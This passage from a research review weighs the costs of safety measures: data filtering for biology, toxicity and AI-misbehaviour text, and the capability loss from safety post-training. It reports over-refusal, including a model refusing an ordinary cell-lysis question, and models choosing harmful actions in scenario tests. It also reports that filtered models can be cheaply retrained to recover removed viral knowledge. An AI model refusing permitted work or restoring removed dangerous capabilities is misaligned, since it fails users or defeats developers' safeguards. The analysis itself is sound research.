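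These numbers look more dramatic than the losses behind them, because $b$ is usually small. If $b$ were 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 56 percent higher than that of the unfiltered model, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss 19 percent higher. The figure of 7,000 is also somewhat fragile, because it depends on where the line runs for models smaller than 61 million weights, and a small error in the slope changes it a lot. Rathi and Radford add that measuring loss favours their method, since training directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. A model could assign low probability to medical vocabulary and still retain some medical knowledge, so the exam results are important as a second kind of evidence.

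Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a similar unit called the compute ratio. It measures how far through its training a single unfiltered model was when its loss equalled the filtered model's final loss. In one test, they trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. The filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on stories about deadlines, one of the omitted topics, meaning that the unfiltered model had reached the same loss 65 percent of the way through training. On the main body of stories, the ratio was 0.96. The compute ratio puts the intended loss of knowledge and the collateral damage on the same scale, which accuracy on two different benchmarks cannot do.

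### Viral proteins

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) applied document-style filtering to the training data of models that read proteins instead of words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the study in October 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

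The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, all using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the dataset. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 percent. The target domain was viral proteins, and everything else counted as worth keeping. This boundary is much sharper than the one between medicine and biology because public databases record which organism a protein comes from.

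Filtering mainly affected predictions on viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the loss on these proteins by 0.161 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The narrowest filter raised it by 0.102, so removing 42 times as many proteins had about 1.6 times the effect. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and a statistical test ruled out changes larger than 0.02. This is stronger evidence that filtering did no harm there than just failing to find a significant drop. However, the team trained each model only once, so the test accounts for variation between proteins but not between training runs.

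Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. One of the tests compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest to the largest model, this correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins when the training data was complete, but by only 0.071 when Maiwald and colleagues had removed viral proteins from it. On non-viral proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins with size, but much less than the unfiltered models did, so the gap widened.

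Rathi and Radford found the same trend in text models, and so did Roland and colleagues, who tested models with up to 5 billion weights. This agreement is encouraging for developers, whose models are far larger than any of these. But the trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

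The intended loss also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, about 77 percent of the added prediction loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so their scores there had the most room to fall. For a developer mainly worried about influenza, the average overstates how much the filtering helped.

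### Whether the loss is permanent

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and performance recovered almost entirely at every model size. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used to train AI models, to match the unfiltered model on the prediction task. At 4 US dollars an hour, that costs 47 to 79 dollars. The cost rose with model size, from about 15 dollars for the model with 650 million weights. Recovery needed at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training.

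The filtered model lacked knowledge of viruses when it was released, so its lower score was an intended loss. It gained that knowledge when the researchers trained it on the missing material, which a model can learn quickly if it already knows a great deal about proteins in general. The loss shouldn't be called permanent if anyone can download the weights and the missing data.

Some of the recovery required no viral data. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. Part of the original gap may therefore have reflected the filtered model's weaker ability to do this kind of task, rather than a lack of information about viruses.

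Dangerous text may be harder for an attacker to replace than viral protein sequences. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of target material, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pre-training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing this filter would cost under 100 dollars in computing if the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those documents to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Attackers mostly don't face that obstacle with viral proteins, because the sequences are public.

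An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the target topics when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training. Connecting such a model to a search engine could therefore restore some of what filtering removed, at least where the information is easy to find.

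How long the loss lasts depends heavily on who holds the weights. The cost of recovering the lost knowledge is central if a company publishes them, but matters less if it keeps them private, because users then need its permission to retrain the model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download, left the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. The AI company Scale and several research groups later reported that harmful knowledge may persist inside the model and that common techniques can recover it. Developers who use a filter to justify open release should publish the cost of undoing it, including the cost of finding the data, next to the score gap.

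Cheap recovery also has an advantage, because a laboratory that works on vaccines can restore the knowledge it needs for the price of a textbook. The restored model may become slightly worse in other areas. In the model with 650 million weights, restoring the viral proteins raised the loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filter itself had.

### When users disagree about the target

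All of these experiments take the target domain as given. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP to define it and left others to decide where acceptable knowledge ends. One WMDP question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. If a model can no longer answer it, that is an intended loss to the biosecurity experts who wrote the test, but a collateral loss to someone developing a gene therapy, who uses such vectors every day.

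O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both parts of MMLU, which gives a cleaner measurement of the remaining subjects. It also means that a fall in virology counts as neither a benefit nor a harm, although many people would care about it. Reporting such subjects as a third group would not settle the disagreement over whether a fall is good or bad, but it would make that disagreement easier to see. A hospital and a government agency could then each judge the same results by their own priorities.

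BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures which biology requests a model refuses. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), experts wrote 542 prompts and placed them in three tiers. One covers a narrow set of topics that could lead to catastrophe, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Another covers risky research that it thinks should be open to verified researchers, and the last covers ordinary biology that it thinks should be open to everyone. The same tiers would work for measuring a filter. Losses in the catastrophic tier would count as intended and losses in ordinary biology as collateral, while the classification of losses in the middle tier would depend on who is using the model.

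Developers do not always draw the line where researchers would. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how saponin breaks open mammalian cells, which is part of a method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other models answered. This was a refusal rather than an effect of filtering, but a data filter based on the same judgment of what is dangerous could remove the knowledge itself. That would be harder to correct, because a company can loosen a refusal for one customer in an afternoon but has to train the model further to add missing knowledge.

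A developer could train one model for the public and another for trusted users. For the second model, Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model further on the removed material, since this costs much less than training a new model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a database of the sensitive material instead, because a filtered model can still use material supplied in its prompt.

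Roland and colleagues tried to get several versions of a model from a single training run. They added small modules to a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. With a module switched off, the model's performance closely matched that of a model trained without text on that subject, both on the removed subject and on those retained. Producing five versions this way took about a fifth of the computation needed to train them separately. A developer can therefore switch virology off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. The public version's lower virology score is then an intended loss, which the laboratory's version avoids.

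## Filtering toxic text and text about misbehaving AI: what else goes with it

Toxicity is a manner of writing that can appear in text on any subject. People insult and threaten each other in film reviews, arguments about football and the dialogue of good novels, so a filter that removes these texts also removes what a model could have learned from them about films or football. Virology is easier to filter because a developer can list its technical terms and remove the pages that use them. Filtering single tokens in toxic text, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* does for medicine, would catch a slur but miss a contemptuous paragraph made of ordinary words.

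### Toxic text and text about toxic things

Most toxicity filters are word lists or classifiers, and both mistake discussion of abuse for abuse. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separate toxic pages, which promote some harm, from topical pages, which only discuss it. A medical article on preventing suicide is topical, but a filter may remove it because it contains the word "self-harm". Mendu and colleagues estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of large web collections and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 percent, so a filter that can't distinguish them would probably remove more topical pages than toxic ones.

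In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that pre-training filters had flagged. One of these explains how doctors scrape off rough skin to examine a wart. The figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately contained many sentences on which systems disagreed. Two students also can't represent readers in general. Stranisci and colleagues also review earlier research on dialect, which found that classifiers mistake slurs reclaimed by queer speakers for abuse and perform worst on text by the groups they are supposed to protect.

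### Whose text the filters remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured the effect of seven filters on mentions of people. The study used five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin were recorded in the database Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

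| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mainly sexual terms | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier, FastText | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity classifier, profanity-check | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Toxicity classifier, Perspective | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
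| Quality classifier, WebText as model | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The sexual word list and two of the toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at roughly two to four times the rate for men. This hardly changes the overall balance of the data, because the filters remove so little. The sexual word list, for example, would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The change in what the data contains about women may matter more. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, though it is not among their most common occupations in the unfiltered data. Part of this is content that a sexual-content filter is meant to remove. Other removals are mistakes. For example, "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list.

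Stranisci and colleagues report larger gaps for transgender people, but these are harder to interpret because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. Among those, the sexual word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of sentences mentioning cisgender people. This shows which filter caught a sentence, but not how often the filters remove text about transgender people.

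The last two rows of the table show quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source. They aren't a substitute for toxicity filters. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and over 90 percent of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. The one modelled on WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the toxic ones, so it raised the share of toxic sentences in the remaining data by about a quarter.

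### What toxicity filters did to scores

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues report the classic experiment on how these filters affect a model's abilities. They pre-trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of two public datasets, C4 and the Pile. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective, which rates text from 0 to 1, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They tried five thresholds. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions before testing it on that task, so a filtered model is less likely to have lost points only because the task was unfamiliar.

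The table shows how filtering C4 changed scores on about 30 question-answering datasets, in percent relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Average | Wikipedia | Web | Biomedicine | Academic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Toxicity, middle | 86% | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
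| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

The average score fell at every step as the toxicity filter got stricter, a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce. Scores fell most on questions about Wikipedia and web pages, and hardly at all on academic questions. Stricter filtering reduced toxic output, as intended, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, which Longpre and colleagues tested on three datasets of offensive and hateful writing. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data from the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

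Quality filters improved most scores, including toxicity recognition by about 2 percent, but they also increased toxic output. The counts by Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest one reason, which is that quality filtering can increase the share of toxic text in the data. Another reason is that books in the Pile had some of the highest predicted quality and also the most profane and sexual content. Leaving out books, 7 percent of the Pile, reduced toxic output by about 6 percent but lowered the question-answering average by 2.7 percent. Neither reason fully explains the increase in toxic output, because removing the highest-quality documents increased it too.

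Longpre and colleagues didn't replace the documents they removed, and they acknowledge that the smaller dataset may explain the lower scores. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of the data. The strictest quality filter removed 54 percent, and the average score still rose slightly. But models may learn less from low-quality documents, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop from toxicity filtering came from having less text. A control that removes harmless text at random would be more informative.

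*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controls for the amount of text removed, using small models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears. Removing toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.39 percent of the training data, reduced measured bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by the same amount but didn't reduce bias as much. At least in these models, the lower scores seem to come from having less text, which a developer could avoid by adding more. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences instead raised performance slightly but reduced bias less than removing them did.

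The advantage of quality filtering may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that low-quality text harms models trained with little compute but benefits large models with enough training. The gains that Longpre and colleagues measured may therefore not predict the gains for today's much larger models.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

A model that has seen little toxic text might also be harder to steer away from producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text from the anonymous forum 4chan to the training data. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 and increased the proportion of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of 5, with two seeds at each proportion.

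They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to find directions that separate toxic text from harmless text. They steered the models by shifting this activity away from the toxic side while the models wrote. In theory, a model that has rarely seen toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so steering disturbs those concepts too. The classifiers were indeed more accurate, by about one percentage point on average, on a model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than on one trained without it.

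The table compares a clean model with one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are collections of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and both toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives each model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Steering | 4chan | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
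| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one without steering, and less toxic with steering of any strength. The benefit on Toxigen peaked at 10 percent. Above that, steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

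The same steering strength raises the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both give a loss near 2.87. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit is therefore large on one test and roughly nil on the other, at least at these strengths.

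The 4chan model's advantage also varied with the training method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered its Toxigen score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for a clean model given the same training. After fine-tuning on example answers instead, the two models scored almost the same. Li and colleagues also attacked strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 percent on the clean one, a difference that could easily be chance.

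The average score on eight common benchmarks was 51 or 52 percent at every proportion of 4chan. When Li and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training, MMLU rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan to 32.8 percent when 4chan made up 20 percent of the data, then fell to 31.4 percent. Because they kept all the clean text and added abuse to it, these small changes give some support to the idea that toxicity filters lower scores because of the length and subject matter of the text they remove, rather than because abuse itself teaches a model much.

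### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) agree that a model needs some contact with harmful material, but they rewrote the material first. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. After safety post-training, all the versions they compared refused nearly every harmful request, so they fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to make models refuse less often, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded.

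With ordinary web data, the success rate was 38.8 percent. Training only on text that scored 0 raised it to 43.8 percent. Adding mildly harmful pages that another model had rewritten with explanations and context lowered it to 33.6 percent. Example refusals based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1 percent, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent. Marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pre-training lowered it to about 8 percent.

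The rise to 43.8 percent is weak evidence that filtering makes a model less safe. It comes from a single comparison, and the explanation that the model was never trained on unsafe patterns is a guess. The later steps are more convincing, although a model pre-trained on many refusals has been trained on almost exactly what the test measures. On nine standard benchmarks, the models trained with rewritten text performed about as well as those trained on raw web data. Maini and colleagues warn that training on only the safest text risks losing factual knowledge.

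O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to durably keep unwanted scientific knowledge out of models, but not to prevent toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible answer is that insults require no rare facts, so a model that has never read one can still compose one from words it learned elsewhere.

### Filtering images

Filtering has had similar side effects in image models. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from an image generator's training data. OpenAI set the filter to miss as few of these pictures as possible, and so discarded about 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men, while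 one trained on the unfiltered data had a weaker skew toward men.

OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and weighted each image by

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4, as if the dataset contained four copies. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that for its next model, the company loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to keep more images of women.

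In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same image model on datasets with 0, 1.2, 5 or 9.6 percent unsafe images and gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were designed to provoke unsafe images. The share of unsafe results rose from 16.6 percent with no unsafe training images to 20.6, 25.5 and 26.4 percent. On ordinary prompts it stayed around 1 percent. After the team removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6 percent of results were still unsafe, so the model can probably compose unsafe pictures from safe parts.

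Filtering had a negligible effect on image quality. The main measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. It was 27.9 for the model trained on the original data and 28.1 for the one trained without unsafe images. FID alone would be poor evidence, since a model trained on only 100,000 images scored 26.5, better than both of these models, which were trained on about 8 million. But another measure showed that that model's images were less varied, and it showed no systematic harm from filtering either. The filter removed 1.2 percent of the data, so the result doesn't rule out harm from one that removes 5 percent, and none of these measures shows whether filtering makes women appear less often.

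### Text about misbehaving AI

Some developers worry that a language model told it is an AI assistant might imitate the rogue computers and deceptive models described in the many stories and research papers on the web. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, which they identified with a word list in 9.3 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, and repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the amount of text the same. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

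The team then posed 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting action. The second column below covers scenarios for which the team had written matching documents, and the third covers those without. The last column is the average score on seven general benchmarks after post-training. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, no matching documents | Benchmark average |
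|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 48 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 45 |

Adding documents worked much better than filtering. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, an approach similar to that of Maini and colleagues. Stories of badly behaved AI raised harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent on the matching scenarios and had no effect on the others. The unfiltered model's 45 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it shows little preference for harm. The improvements are still large enough to be convincing, and part of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action in 34 percent of the matching scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on stories of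 well-behaved AI.

Filtering lowered the benchmark average by about one point. Half of that drop came from a test of handling individual letters, which has no obvious connection with stories about AI. The loss therefore looks small, and it may be partly chance, since Tice and colleagues trained each model only once.

Adding documents lowered the average by more, but the drop varied widely between benchmarks. PIQA, which has two options per question, fell from 66 to 55 percent, losing about two thirds of its score above chance. ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, fell from 85 to 74 percent. When the team added the documents only in roughly the last tenth of training, ARC Easy fell by two points, but MMLU fell from 53 to 47 percent. The benchmark average with this late addition was 47 percent.

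Tice and colleagues suggest that the original dataset was unusually well matched to some of these tests, because its makers had tuned it on benchmarks that included MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Almost any addition might then lower the scores. The results fit this explanation fairly well. When documents were added throughout training, the average fell by about 7 points on those four benchmarks but by only 1 on the other three. This isn't proof, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 percent on one of the other three, which left little room for a fall.

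### Which losses are collateral

If a toxicity filter makes a model worse at biomedical questions, that is collateral loss, because the filter was not meant to reduce medical ability. If the cause is a smaller dataset, users still get a worse model, but the developer can avoid the loss without putting the toxic text back. Poorer recognition of abuse is also collateral loss. Moderators need that ability, and the 4chan experiment suggests that developers may need it too, to steer the model away from abuse.

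Filtering can also unintentionally remove harmless text about women or transgender people, but this loss may not show up in a score gap at all. It would hardly affect scores on a test of school science or grade-school mathematics. Developers would have to look for it directly, as OpenAI did when it counted words in captions.

How to interpret other losses depends on what the benchmark contains. Higher perplexity on abusive posts is intended, but the same rise on a collection of novels is harder to classify, since it may come from seeing fewer swear words in training or from a weaker grasp of dialogue. The lower MMLU and PIQA scores in *Alignment Pretraining* could reflect lost knowledge or just a poorer match between the training data and those tests. Testing the same science and common sense with benchmarks that the dataset's makers had not used for tuning would help to distinguish the two.

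## Post-training: forgotten skills and withheld answers

Filtering pre-training data changes what a model learns, while post-training starts with a model that already knows a great deal. Safety training during post-training can lower a benchmark score in two ways. The model can lose a skill because the training changed the weights that the skill depended on, or it can keep the skill and decline to use it. Suppose a benchmark asks which common painkiller damages the liver in an overdose. A model that has forgotten the answer names the wrong drug, while a model trained to be cautious about medicine tells the user to see a doctor. Both answers score zero. A developer has to train a forgotten skill back in, as with knowledge filtered out of the pre-training data, but can often recover a withheld answer by making the model refuse less often or by loosening a classifier that blocks replies.

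### How a model forgets

A model's skills share the same weights. Fine-tuning on refusals adjusts those weights to make refusals more probable, and nothing in that training checks whether the same adjustment makes the model worse at algebra. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the damage to reasoning from one small training step as

$$\text{damage} \approx -\eta \, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

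where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The gradients $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the directions in which changing the weights would most quickly increase the model's errors on safety and on reasoning. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, their product is positive and a step that improves safety also improves reasoning. If they point in roughly opposite ways, the product is negative and reasoning suffers. Sun and colleagues therefore remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient before each step:

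$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2} \, g_r$$

This protects only the skills in the data used to calculate $g_r$, which in this case covered mathematics, programming and general questions. A skill missing from that data, such as translation, could still get worse.

Earlier researchers had simpler remedies. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT lost points in reading comprehension and translation during reinforcement learning, and they mixed ordinary pre-training text back in. The training then maximised

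$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \pi(z) \right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The $\beta$ term penalises drifting away from $\pi_0$, and the $\gamma$ term rewards the model for still predicting pre-training text $z$. Adding the pre-training text reduced the losses and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests. Increasing $\beta$ instead worked less well. Questions about a passage give a model little reason to refuse, so forgetting is the likelier explanation for these losses, and it fits the fact that more pre-training text helped.

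The effect also depended on model size. When Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's models to be helpful and harmless, small models lost points on many benchmarks, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights scored higher than before on tests without worked examples in the prompt. A larger model may have more room to learn new behaviour without disturbing old skills, but this is a guess.

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit forgetting, and the best was also one of the simplest. They averaged the weights from before and after reinforcement learning:

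$$\theta = (1 - \alpha) \, \theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha \, \theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the averaged model kept much of the new behaviour and recovered some of the old skills. Using different values of $\alpha$ for different layers improved the trade-off further.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained even with such methods, and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. "Inevitably" is too strong, because Bai and colleagues' larger models improved.

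### Safety training in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before giving its final answer. Developers usually produce one by further training a chat model on mathematics and similar problems, which tends to weaken its refusals. They can then restore the refusals with another round of safety training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses in that last round. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. In one dataset, every reply was the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the replies contained long reasoning written by another model. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, on GPQA (PhD-level science questions with four options) and on MATH-500 (500 competition problems). The last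 column gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

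Training on the short refusals lowered scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. The scores alone can't establish that the model forgot its mathematics. After 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning, it may have stopped working problems out at length, or it may have refused some of them. Huang and colleagues report accuracy without separating refusals from wrong answers. The loss from SafeChain is smaller and less certain, and the ten-point fall on AIME amounts to three problems.

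Results from two other models suggest that losses in ability are not proportional to gains in safety. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, by only one point, but it also made the model only slightly safer. LIMO32B, a third reasoning model, lost eight points on GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same reasoning model. Before fine-tuning, they had the model rephrase the safety examples in its own words, and kept the original wording where the result rambled or commented on the task. The table compares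 the two versions of three datasets. DirectRefusal is the set of short refusals from the earlier study. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, and safety is the average percentage of safe replies on three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safety, original wording | Safety, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
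| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety before any of this training. On two of the three datasets, the reworded refusals did far less damage to the model's mathematics than the originals, which suggests that the unfamiliar text, rather than refusing itself, caused much of the loss. Rewording probably also replaced the fixed short reasoning in DirectRefusal with something longer and more varied, which may account for part of the improvement there. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. Models seem able to learn to refuse with very little training, so developers may be doing more damage than they need to.

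MMLU-Pro, one of the four benchmarks, is a harder version of MMLU. Most of its questions have ten options, so guessing earns roughly 10 percent. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3 percent on more than 12,000 questions. A model that had forgotten everything would score higher by guessing, so forgetting alone can't explain the score. Many of the replies must have contained no answer that the scoring program could use, because the model refused, ran out of space or used the wrong format. The evaluation allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer combined. Unfinished answers may have been common before safety training too, since the reasoning model scored only 28.7 percent, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size.

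Reported losses are much smaller for the more recent methods. Sun and colleagues compared their method of making a 7-billion-weight reasoning model safer with five others. The model averaged 65.5 percent on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge before safety training, 64.8 after their method, and between 60.0 and 63.5 after the others. AIME's 30 problems count for a fifth of this average, so missing one more of them would lower it by about 0.7 points, as much as their method did. Across all methods and model sizes, the changes ranged from a loss of 9.0 points to a gain of 1.5.

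### Separating refusals from wrong answers

Results for each item are enough to separate most of the points lost to refusals from the rest. Suppose the original model gets 80 of 100 items right. After safety training, the model refuses 10 items, of which the original got 7 right. It answers the other 90 and gets 74 right, where the original got 73. The score falls by six points:

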